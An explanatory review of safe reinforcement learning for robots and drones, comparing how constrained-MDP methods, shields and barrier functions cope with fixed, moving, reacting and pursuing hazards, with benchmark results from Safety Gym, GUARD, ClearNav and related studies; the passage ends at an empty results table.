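# Safe Learning Around Fixed Hazards and Around Other Moving Agents

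## What changes when a hazard moves

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, such as a delivery robot, a drone or a self-driving car, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures its progress on a task. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. An action that earns a high reward now can reduce later rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats such delayed consequences as a central difficulty of the subject.

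In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain events, called *constraint violations*, or keep them rare. The standard example is a collision, and another is entering a forbidden area. The problem is easiest when the hazard stays in one place, like a wall or a pillar. People, cars and other robots move. Some of them change course in response to the agent, and a few may be trying to hit it.

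### Rewards, costs and a budget

The usual mathematical form of the problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, a reward *r* and a cost *c*. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays within a budget *b*. In the form that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give, slightly simplified, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

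$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step *t*, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

The average matters a lot once hazards move. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, γ is 1, and the budget is 0.01. The agent may then collide in one episode out of a hundred. If a person crosses its path in exactly one episode out of a hundred, a policy that hits the person every time but never hits anything else stays within the budget. Gu and colleagues also describe stricter constraints, such as a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the budget, or a limit that applies at every step.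 They warn that an overly conservative budget can ruin performance on the task, so setting the budget to zero is not an easy solution.

### Shields

An agent trained with a cost learns to avoid violations by committing some. A *shield*, or safety filter, is meant to prevent violations by checking each action the policy chooses before it reaches the motors, and replacing the action if it is unsafe.

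Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, build such shields from a model of the environment. Before training, their software computes the risk of each action in each state, meaning the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The user sets a risk threshold, which is 0.05 over 15 steps in their sample code. A *pre-shield* limits the policy to actions below the threshold, or to the least risky ones if every action is too risky. A *post-shield* replaces the policy's chosen action with another, perhaps braking, when the choice is too risky.

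All of this depends on knowledge that the policy does not need. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists three possible sources of it, which are a model of the dynamics, a predefined safe set, and an outside supervisor. The model can be little more than a map if the hazard is fixed, but otherwise it has to include how the hazard behaves, and the designer must decide what to assume about that. Pranger and Könighofer support both assigning probabilities to the hazard's next move and modeling a game in which the hazard always makes the move that is worst for the agent.

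A classical shield, which rules out bad states altogether, can be safe without ever blocking an agent that was already behaving safely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can have both properties once the specification tolerates some probability of harm. A designer who must account for an unpredictable pedestrian will often have to tolerate some risk, because demanding zero risk may leave the agent with no permitted action.

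### Four kinds of hazard

The agent's state is *x*. The hazard's state, *y*, consists of its position, velocity and whatever else governs its motion. Four kinds of hazard differ in what determines how *y* changes.

| Hazard | What determines its motion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hazard | Nothing: its position stays the same for the whole episode | A pillar |
| Moving hazard | *y* alone | A trolley on a rail |
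| Reacting hazard | *y* and *x* | A pedestrian who steps aside, or fails to |
| Adversarial agent | *y*, *x* and the aim of causing a violation | A drone in pursuit |

A hazard counts as reacting, rather than just moving, only if it responds to the robot. In the simulations of *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026), 10 to 30 obstacles move around a square 25 m on a side and push away from one another as people in a crowd do. They don't detect the robot, so it alone must avoid collisions, and they count as moving hazards even though they react to each other.

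An agent also cannot always tell by looking whether a hazard is fixed. *RA-Nav* (2026), a navigation system for drones, has a separate category for standing pedestrians and parked vehicles, which are still but able to move. It gives them the highest collision risk, above objects already in motion, because software often misclassifies them as static.

Other agents' reactions can make the agent's job easier. Two robots can pass each other quickly if each takes half of the evasive action. But Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that the guarantee behind the best-known method for sharing evasive action holds only if every agent follows the same rule, and pedestrians and human drivers do not. If the other agents also learn, the natural model is a constrained Markov game, in which all agents' joint actions determine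 the rewards and costs.

### What the agent has to know

In a Markov decision process, the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the hazard is fixed, the agent's own motion and the hazard's position are enough. If the hazard moves, the state also has to include its velocity, because a trolley at a given position could be rolling towards the agent or away from it.

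*Geometry-Evolving Barrier Functions for Safety Evaluation in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Belardinelli and Abate, 2026) treats the robot and obstacle as one system. If each has *n* state variables, the combined system has 2*n*. This doubling makes the standard exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, much harder to compute. The method works backwards from the collision states to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable, using a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables. A wheeled robot with two coordinates and a heading needs three, and an obstacle that also needs three brings the total to six. Using relative positions can remove some variables, but a second obstacle soon adds as many back.

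An agent may not observe a hazard's velocity even when that velocity is part of the state. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tests a robot that crosses a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight still obstacles and four that drift at up to 0.6 m/s. The robot measures distances with 32 laser beams, but a single scan contains no information about how the obstacles are moving, so an obstacle at rest and one on a collision course can produce the same readings.

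The common remedy is to give the policy some history. Agents that play Atari games often receive the last few frames together, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls frame stacking. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. In the arena above, the fastest obstacle would move 6 cm between two scans a tenth of a second apart. Each reading has about 2 cm of measurement noise, so a short history should be enough to estimate the obstacle's speed roughly. But history cannot reveal a decision that the hazard has not yet made, so a pedestrian's last ten positions are little help in predicting whether she will stop at the kerb.

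When hazards move, whether a position is safe also depends on the time. *Differentiable Optimization Based Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) therefore writes the safe set, the positions outside all obstacles, as a function of time. A patch of floor can be in the set at one moment and outside it two seconds later. In a known scene with only fixed hazards, an engineer could compute the safe states once, before the robot ran.

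Derajić distinguishes *collision-free* states, where the robot is not currently in contact with an obstacle, from *safe* states, where some sequence of actions will avoid contact for good. A car five metres from a wall at high speed is collision-free but may already be unable to avoid hitting it. Around a fixed obstacle, the region where collision is unavoidable extends towards the approaching robot by about its braking distance. Around a moving obstacle, the region's shape depends on the relative motion of the robot and the obstacle, and it can include states far from the obstacle.

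### A braking example

Take a robot that travels in a straight line at *v* = 2 m/s and can brake at *b* = 2 m/s². It needs *v*/*b* = 1 second to stop, and in that second it covers

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{4}{4}=1\text{ m}.$$

If the hazard ahead is fixed, 1 m of room is enough. If the hazard approaches at *V* = 1.5 m/s, it covers 1.5 m while the robot is braking, and the robot needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+V\,\frac{v}{b}=1+1.5=2.5\text{ m}.$$

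If the hazard can also accelerate at 1 m/s², it can cover another ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5 m in that second, which brings the total to 3 m. The robot is the same in all three cases. It needs the extra room only because the hazard can move while the robot is stopping, so a longer stopping time requires more room. The region the hazard could reach, called its worst-case occupancy, therefore grows the further ahead the robot has to plan.

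These figures assume that the robot brakes immediately. A 0.1-second delay at constant speed adds 0.2 m for the fixed hazard and 0.35 m for the one approaching at 1.5 m/s.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derived distances of this type, including the delay, and used a computer theorem prover to prove them sufficient. They proved that the robot never collides with fixed obstacles, but for obstacles with a known top speed they proved only *passive safety*, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving.

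The weaker wording is necessary because a robot that has stopped can still be hit. If the robot in the example brakes when the hazard is 4 m away, it stops with 1.5 m to spare, and one second later the hazard, still travelling at 1.5 m/s, runs into it. They avoid the collision only if the hazard yields or the robot gets out of the way. Near a fixed hazard, a stopped robot can stay stopped indefinitely, so standing still is the simplest terminal safe set, meaning the set of states in which a fallback plan may end. A fallback plan can't rely on standing still when hazards move.

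Mitsch and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, *passive friendly safety*, under which the robot must also leave the other party enough room to stop. Suppose the hazard is moving at 1.5 m/s, needs half a second to react, and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.75 m before it reacts and about 0.56 m while braking, so the robot has to begin its own stop when the hazard is about 3.8 m away instead of 2.5 m. The standard suits hazards that react and try to avoid a collision. If the other agent is adversarial, the extra distance gives the robot only a little more time.

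A robot must drive more slowly to keep the additional distance. Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast a robot may go if it accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and revises its decision every 0.05 s. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, it may travel at 1.48 m/s if obstacles are fixed, but only 0.77 m/s if they may move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the limit falls from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. A stronger robot that accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², but revises its decision only every 0.1 s, may go through the doorway at 0.63 m/s if obstacles are fixed, and cannot go through at all if they may move at 2 m/s. These speeds were calculated from a proven formula, not measured on a robot, and they assume that an obstacle always does the worst thing its top speed permits.

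### The barrier condition

Braking distances deal with an emergency stop. Many shields use a rule that acts earlier and more gently. A *barrier function* *h* is a function of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe. The shield permits only actions for which

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of *h* and α is a positive constant. Far from danger *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all.

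Let *h* be the gap between robot and hazard in metres, and let α be 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed *v* and the hazard at speed *V*, the gap changes at the rate −(*v* + *V*), and the condition becomes

$$v\le \alpha h-V .$$

At a gap of 1 m, the robot may approach a fixed hazard at up to 1 m/s. If the hazard moves towards the robot at 0.6 m/s, that limit falls to 0.4 m/s. If the hazard approaches at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.5 m/s or faster. In the general formula, the hazard's motion contributes a separate term, the rate at which *h* would change if the robot stood still. *Obstacle Avoidance for Unicycle-Modelled Mobile Robots with Time-varying Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that this term is zero for static obstacles. A shield that omits the term is therefore still correct for a pillar, but it lets the robot approach an oncoming cyclist too fast.

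A hazard that moves away loosens the limit, so a guarantee that assumes static obstacles can also cover some moving ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design that links a machine-learning component to a safety layer in an autonomous vehicle, assumes static obstacles, but its guarantee still holds for obstacles that move away because their motion only gives the vehicle more room to stop. It leaves crossing and adversarial traffic as an open problem.

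If a hazard approaches at a steady 0.6 m/s, the formula reduces the robot's permitted speed to zero at a gap of 0.6 m. Any closer and the robot must back away, at a speed that approaches 0.6 m/s as the gap closes. It must therefore be able to match the hazard's speed and have free space behind it for as long as the hazard keeps coming. Some situations have no solution. *Differentiable Optimization Based Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* explicitly excludes two of them: a robot with its base bolted to the floor, and a robot much less agile than the obstacle.

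The plain gap is also too simple a barrier for most machines, because it assumes the robot can change speed instantly. If a robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 1 m from a hazard approaching at 0.6 m/s, it should be moving at 0.4 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², the robot takes 0.8 s to reach that speed. In that time the two would close 1.44 m, which is more than the gap. Practical barriers therefore include speed and braking limits in *h*.

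Even then, the result is only as good as the forecast of the hazard's motion. Sah, Banday and Keshavan (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles*, tested a barrier that assumes each obstacle keeps its current velocity. They simulated a car-like robot among 15 obstacles that turned and accelerated smoothly, none of them seeking a collision. The barrier function went negative at some point in 54% of the runs, and the robot collided in 10%. They call the failure silent because the controller still satisfies its own condition, computed from the assumed motion, when the true condition no longer holds. In a separate demonstration with five adversarial obstacles, the robot crashed even though the controller met its own condition on 92% of control cycles.

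They shrink the safe set in advance to allow for the worst an obstacle could do by accelerating and turning. Violations and collisions fell, the robot still reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, and the detours were modest. The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the robot can out-manoeuvre the obstacle. In crowded scenes, the strict version sometimes left the robot with no permissible action. Versions that only penalised breaches of the worst-case condition had fewer collisions but carry no such guarantee.

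### Safety and the task

A robot that never moves will rarely break a rule about moving collisions, so a safety result means little unless the task result is reported with it. Planning for the worst case in a dense crowd is known to cause what Derajić and others call the freezing robot problem, in which the planner finds no admissible way forward. Similarly, to prove that their robot could get across a crossroads, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because a vehicle that parks in the middle can block the robot forever without touching it.

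Evaluating any safety method means checking whether it still works at each step from fixed to moving, reacting and adversarial hazards, and how much of the task the agent gives up to use it.

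## Benchmark tasks with fixed, moving and pursuing hazards

A direct way to measure the effect of motion is to train the same algorithm twice, once among fixed hazards and once among moving ones. Three related sets of simulated tasks nearly allow this comparison. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the first, Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged it, and *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added hazards that chase the robot.

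### The hazards and what they cost

In Safety Gym, a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The simulator rearranges the objects at random before each episode, so the robot cannot memorize a route.

Most of the hazards are fixed. Hazard zones are circles on the floor that the robot can enter but should not. Pillars are rigid obstacles, and vases are fragile blocks that stay put unless something knocks them. Only the *gremlins* move by themselves. Ray and colleagues describe them as quick objects that the robot has to avoid. According to the *Objects* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, objects of this type follow a set pattern that a physical bump can disturb. Gremlins therefore move without reacting to a robot that keeps its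 distance.

By default, each time step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the robot's cost, whatever it touched. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on total cost is 25. Touching a gremlin for one step adds 1, while spending 40 steps in a hazard zone adds 40. The cost doesn't depend on speed or fault, so it rises by the same amount whether a gremlin runs into a parked robot or the robot drives into the gremlin.

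GUARD's *ghosts* do respond to the robot. If the robot is at *x* and the ghost at *y*, the ghost's velocity is

$$\dot y=\begin{cases} v_1\,(x-y) & \text{if } \lVert x-y\rVert>r_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \lVert x-y\rVert\le r_1,\end{cases}$$

where $v_1$ and $r_1$ are constants that the user sets. A ghost that strays too far from the centre of the arena heads back there instead. Zhao and colleagues call the ghosts adversarial, but this is a mild form of pursuit. If $v_1$ is 0.1 per second, a ghost 3 m away approaches at 0.3 m/s and a ghost 1 m away at only 0.1 m/s. At distance $r_1$ it stops. If $r_1$ is larger than the ghost's radius, the ghost never reaches the robot by its own motion, and contact happens only when the robot closes the remaining gap.

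### The Lagrangian method

Two methods for learning under a cost budget serve as the standard baselines on these tasks. The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. Let $J_R$ be a policy's average reward per episode, $J_C$ its average cost and *b* the budget. The method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big).$$

The weight λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats a short cycle. The robot runs its current policy for some episodes, and the algorithm measures the average reward and cost. It then changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and finally adjusts the price:

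$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-b)\big),$$

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard zone gains 2 units of reward and incurs 10 units of cost. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 1, so the shortcut is worth taking. If the average cost is 65, the budget is 25 and the step size η is 0.005, λ rises by 0.005 × (65 − 25) = 0.2. At λ = 0.3 the penalty is 3, more than the reward gained, and the policy learns to go around the zone.

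Once the cost drops below the budget of 25, though, the penalty per unit of cost starts to fall, and eventually the robot does better by taking the short cut again. Ji and colleagues observed this oscillation. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds this penalty to a widely used algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), spent more of its training far above or far below the budget than the other standard method did. A version that also responds to how fast the cost is changing, as a PID controller does, spent less time far above the budget. A high initial penalty makes early exploration safer but can stop the robot from learning the task, and a large η makes the oscillation worse.

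### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) applies the budget to each update. It extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm without a cost constraint that keeps each new policy close to the last one. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO chooses the next by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_R\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta,\qquad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C\big]\le b .$$

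The *advantage* $A_R$ is how much more reward an action earns than the current policy's average in the same state, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The limit δ matters because the algorithm estimates both advantages from the old policy's experience, and those estimates are unreliable for a very different policy.

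The last condition requires the new policy's forecast cost to be within the budget. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. If the current cost is 20 and the candidate policy's average cost advantage is 0.03, the forecast is 20 + 100 × 0.03 = 23, which is within a budget of 25. An advantage of 0.06 gives 26, so CPO rejects the candidate.

In theory, CPO limits how far any update can exceed the budget, a guarantee that the Lagrangian method lacks. But CPO relies on linear approximations of reward and cost, and Ray and colleagues found that the approximation errors kept it over budget on virtually all of their tasks. Averaged over 18 tasks, CPO's excess cost was 59% of that of PPO, which ignores cost, compared with 2–3% for the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO. However, CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward, while the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO kept only 33% and 24%, respectively.

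### What a budget of 25 permits

Both methods constrain an average, so neither forbids collisions. A robot meets the standard budget if it is in contact with something for 25 steps in every episode. It also meets the budget if it has no contact in 39 episodes and is in contact for all 1,000 steps of the fortieth, since that also averages 25 steps per episode.

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each type of object, but Ray and colleagues add these costs together and set a single limit on the total. An agent may therefore incur all of its permitted cost from gremlins. The published totals also don't show how much of the cost came from moving hazards.

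The agent also makes contact throughout training. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps. An agent at exactly the budgeted rate would take 250,000 unsafe steps in that time, which is tolerable only in a simulator.

Zhao and colleagues set the budget to zero instead. None of their algorithms achieved an average cost of zero on any task in which a robot had to reach a goal, whether the hazards were fixed or moving. Setting the budget to zero trains the algorithm to reduce cost, but it does not make the policy safe.

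### Fixed hazards against gremlins

Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task has only fixed hazards, while its Button task adds gremlins. Ji and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both. These are their results for the Point robot at the easier of the two constrained levels:

| Algorithm | Goal: reward | Goal: cost | Button: reward | Button: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 26.3 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 151.4 |
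| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 37.6 | 5.8 | 33.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | 7.1 | 32.3 |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 8.2 | 26.3 | −0.1 | 20.9 |
| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | 3.2 | 40.2 |

Four of the eight constrained algorithms tested stayed within the budget of 25 on Goal, and one did on Button. With the Car robot, four did on Goal and two on Button. In all three Button successes, the reward was near or below zero, so the robot stayed within budget without doing the task. The runs date from 2023, and newer algorithms may do better.

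Individual figures in such tables depend heavily on the implementation. Ji and colleagues also ran two older implementations of CPO, and on Goal with the Point robot both had a cost of about 50, nearly twice that of their own version. The direction of the change between tasks is more reliable. CPO had a higher cost on Button than on Goal in all three implementations, with both the Point and Car robots. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rose in only two of the six comparisons, but its reward fell in all six. This fits how the methods work. TRPO-Lagrangian keeps raising its penalty on cost until the policy is cautious enough, so a harder task mainly lowers reward. CPO has no penalty that builds up with past violations, so a harder task raises cost more.

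All of this cannot be attributed to motion, because the tasks differ in other ways. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task has eight hazard zones and one vase, and touching the vase does not count as a safety violation. The *Button* task has four hazard zones, four gremlins and four buttons in an area of the same size, and pressing a wrong button also counts as a violation. The Button robot therefore has more things to avoid, including three buttons that look just like its target.

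The harder version of Goal has ten hazard zones and ten vases in a somewhat larger area, and nothing in it moves by itself. Unlike in the easier version, the vases also incur cost. PPO's cost with the Point robot rises from 48 to 159, slightly more than its cost on the easier Button task. With the Car robot, TRPO-Lagrangian's reward falls from 27.5 to 3.3 and its cost rises from 27 to 47. Crowding the floor with fixed objects can therefore worsen results about as much as the whole change from Goal to Button.

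Button also makes gremlins' motion hard to predict, because the robot's 16 simulated distance readings for each type of object do not include velocity. Ji and colleagues used plain feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier readings and so cannot estimate it. Part of the gap between the tasks may therefore come from poor information rather than a limit of the learning method.

### Eight hazards against eight ghosts

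GUARD provides a cleaner comparison because the robot has the same goal-reaching task and cost rule whether it is among eight hazard zones or eight ghosts. Zhao and colleagues report results in both settings for nine robots, with a cost budget of zero and two training runs per result. The table gives the average cost per episode, first with fixed hazards and then with ghosts.

| Robot | TRPO, which ignores cost | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
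|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.5 → 6.8 | 2.5 → 2.1 | 3.2 → 2.6 |
| Swimmer (three links) | 11.4 → 13.6 | 4.3 → 2.1 | 9.2 → 9.5 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8.0 → 10.4 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 9.9 |
| Walker (two legs) | 9.8 → 9.9 | 3.4 → 2.5 | 8.0 → 9.2 |
| Humanoid | 8.2 → 10.0 | 7.7 → 6.7 | 6.1 → 10.3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 7.3 → 8.2 | 6.4 → 4.5 | 8.1 → 7.6 |
| Arm with three joints | 23.9 → 35.7 | 2.1 → 7.5 | 22.1 → 15.2 |
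| Arm with six joints | 15.0 → 49.0 | 6.9 → 8.4 | 13.0 → 22.5 |
| Drone | 1.7 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.0 → 1.2 |

Zhao and colleagues write that TRPO's cost rises for every robot, but in their figures it falls for Point and barely changes for Walker and Drone. They also conclude, mainly from the Point results, that safe learning algorithms are resilient to harder hazards. A simpler explanation is that ghosts are no harder for Point than fixed hazards, because an agile robot can outrun a pursuer that slows down as it gets close. Even when trained with TRPO, which is not designed to avoid hazards, Point touches ghosts no more often than it enters fixed zones, and its reward hardly changes.

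Robots that are harder to control show a pattern like the one on Button. CPO's cost rises for six of the nine robots. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost falls for six, but four of those six also lose reward, with Hopper's reward dropping from 24.2 to 14.2. TRPO's cost increases most for the two arms, which cannot retreat because their bases are fixed. The results for the arms are also the least reliable. For the three-joint arm, TRPO's reward rises from 19.9 to 94.7 when ghosts replace the fixed zones. Pursuit alone can hardly explain that increase, and two training runs are too few to rule out chance.

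One of GUARD's other methods, the *safety layer*, is a learned shield that replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that should keep the cost within the limit. It forecasts the next cost by adding the estimated effect of the robot's action to the present cost. Replacing fixed zones with ghosts raises the safety layer's cost for eight of the nine robots, from 12.7 to 20.4 for Walker and from 10.1 to 17.1 for Humanoid, much steeper increases than TRPO's. This may be because the forecast leaves out the ghosts' motion. If the robot's action is zero, the predicted change in cost is also zero, even when a ghost is approaching. A barrier function that leaves out the hazard's motion has the same flaw.

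### Reacting hazards

The ghosts are the only hazards in these comparisons that respond to a robot at a distance, and their response follows one fixed rule. They do not predict where the robot is going, cut off its escape or coordinate with each other. They also do not step aside, so a robot gains nothing by signalling its intentions or waiting its turn, as it might with a pedestrian. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out the safety concerns that arise when people and machines work together.

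The agent can also learn a hazard's rule of movement if that rule never changes, just as it can learn the friction of the floor. GUARD's simpler robots train for 6 million steps. Each episode has a new layout, but the ghosts behave the same way throughout training and in the final measurement. A low cost at the end shows that the policy has adapted to this kind of pursuit, but it is little evidence of how the policy would cope with a hazard that moved in an unfamiliar way.

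## Navigation policies trained among still obstacles and tested among moving ones

In GUARD, robots faced the same kind of hazard in training and in the final test. Outside a benchmark, a robot may learn in an empty warehouse and later work in one with forklifts. If it then collides more often, moving obstacles may be harder for every policy, even one trained among them, or this policy may have learned habits that are safe only around still obstacles. Practice among moving obstacles could correct those habits. A designer who adds moving obstacles to the training also needs to know whether the policy will get worse among still ones.

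### Drones that had never met a moving obstacle

Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, trained two drone policies among still obstacles only, then tested both among moving ones. The drone has a single forward-facing depth camera with an 89-degree field of view. It also receives a command that points straight at the goal regardless of obstacles, so the policy has to use the camera images to steer around them. The policy is a recurrent network, so it has some memory of earlier images.

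Both policies learned in a differentiable simulator, which let the training program calculate how a small change in the policy would alter a whole flight. The program then adjusted the policy to lower a total penalty. Training began in an empty walled arena and continued in scenes cluttered with still obstacles.

For the baseline policy, the penalty grows when the drone flies towards a nearby obstacle. The second policy, ClearNav, also learns to face the way its route leads and to avoid flying sideways, so that it moves where its camera points. In addition, it pays a penalty for speed near obstacles:

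$$\lVert v\rVert\; e^{-2\max(0,\;d-\delta)} .$$

Here *v* is the drone's velocity, *d* its distance from the nearest obstacle and δ a safety margin. Half a metre outside the margin, a drone flying at 2 m/s receives a penalty of 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, while a hovering drone receives none.

| Test scenes | Baseline: success | Baseline: collisions | ClearNav: success | ClearNav: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
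| Still obstacles (18 scenarios) | 90.3% | 8.2% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Moving obstacles (11 scenarios) | 64.0% | 36.0% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Still and moving together (5 scenarios) | 71.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

ClearNav collided nine times as often among moving obstacles as among still ones, and the baseline more than four times as often. The cluttered still scenes in the table, which neither policy had seen before, are a fairer point of comparison than the baseline's training flights. The baseline succeeded on about 99% of those flights, but they took place in scenes like the empty arena of the first training stage, so comparing that rate with its 64% among moving obstacles would mix the effect of motion with the effect of clutter.

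Crowding does not explain the drop, because the moving scenes held 10 to 18 obstacles and the baseline succeeded in 87.5% of flights among 80 stationary ones. Layout is harder to rule out. The stationary obstacles clustered around the goal, while the moving ones drifted, crossed the drone's path, circled the goal or swung back and forth. Results also varied a lot between arrangements. Among obstacles crossing at 1 m/s, the baseline succeeded in 67% of flights in one test and 83% in another.

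ClearNav's advantage over the baseline is also less certain when obstacles move. Among still obstacles, it did better in 17 of 18 scenarios and worse in none. Among moving obstacles, it did better in seven scenarios, worse in three and the same in one. With only 24 flights per policy in each scenario, Azad and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance (*p* = 0.084).

To isolate the effect of obstacle speed, the researchers varied only that speed and kept the same layout of crossing obstacles. They tested the baseline and a version with the speed penalty but without ClearNav's other additions.

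| Obstacle speed | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: success | 83% | 79% | 50% | 71% | 38% |
| With speed penalty: success | 96% | 54% | 58% | 71% | 33% |

Both policies did far worse at 5 m/s than at 1 m/s, and the speed penalty gave no consistent advantage. The decline in success was not steady, probably because the samples are small. With 24 flights per figure, chance alone can easily shift a success rate by ten points.

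The training penalties suggest why the baseline struggles with moving obstacles. Its penalty for approaching an obstacle counts only the drone's own velocity, so a drone that hovers while an obstacle flies at it receives no approach penalty. The speed penalty also teaches the drone to slow down near any obstacle, because slowing down always minimizes that penalty. Azad and colleagues point out that when the drone and obstacle are closing at 5 m/s, the safe response may be to accelerate away.

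A drone that flies only where its camera points will rarely hit a still obstacle it has not seen, but a moving one can approach from the side or from behind, outside the camera's view.

### An arm that learned from corrections

The drones learned about obstacles only from still ones. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether one extra lesson learned around still obstacles would help around moving ones. They used a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

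The arm practised placing a mango in a container without touching nearby objects. At each step, a shield calculated a safer movement if one was necessary, but the arm still carried out the model's original action. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a selection of these corrections and on actions that had worked without correction. Average success across ten tasks with still obstacles rose from 66.0% to 74.5%, although only one of those tasks had supplied training data.

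They then tested the updated model on two tasks in which an obstacle moved through the workspace, with 18 starting positions for each. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 72.2% when the arm had to push a peach, but stayed at 5.6% when it had to push a tomato.

The gain on the peach is three more successes. Across both tasks, the updated model succeeded from six starting positions where the original had failed, and failed from three where the original had succeeded. The other 27 results did not change. If the update had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about half the time (*p* = 0.51). At least eight of the nine changed results would have had to be improvements to pass the usual 5% threshold. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether what the model learned carries over.

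Cui and colleagues looked for reasons why there might be no gain. The shield responded to the moving obstacles, calling for a correction on 28.6% of the steps with unsafe contact and only 11.8% of the others. The obstacles were also not hard to predict over the short times involved. Assuming that an obstacle kept its current velocity gave an error of only 10–29% of the hazard's radius, although the calculation used the true velocity from the simulator.

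Training on moving obstacles did not clearly solve the problem either. A model updated separately on a task with a moving obstacle reached 72.2% success on the peach and 16.7% on the tomato, and neither result differed reliably from the original model's. A second round of training lowered success on the moving-obstacle task from 86% to 70%.

### How hard motion remains after practice

In *NavRL++*, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) trained a navigation policy among still and moving obstacles together. The policy sets the velocity of a drone or a four-legged robot, and it receives separate data on the two kinds of obstacle. Still obstacles are represented by 144 distances, measured in different directions through a local map. For up to five moving obstacles, the policy receives position, velocity and size, now and at half-second intervals over the past two seconds.

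In both training and testing, the moving obstacles travel at up to 1.5 m/s and change direction at random intervals of up to two seconds. The robot can move at 2 m/s. The test area is 40 m square and holds 300, 350 or 400 still obstacles, either alone or with 60, 80 or 100 moving ones. The simulator also adds noise, delays and missed detections like those a real robot would experience.

The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the robot reached its goal in time. NavRL is the group's earlier system, from 2025, and the rows below it are for versions of NavRL with changes added.

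| Policy | 300 still | 300 still + 60 moving | 350 still | 350 still + 80 moving | 400 still | 400 still + 100 moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
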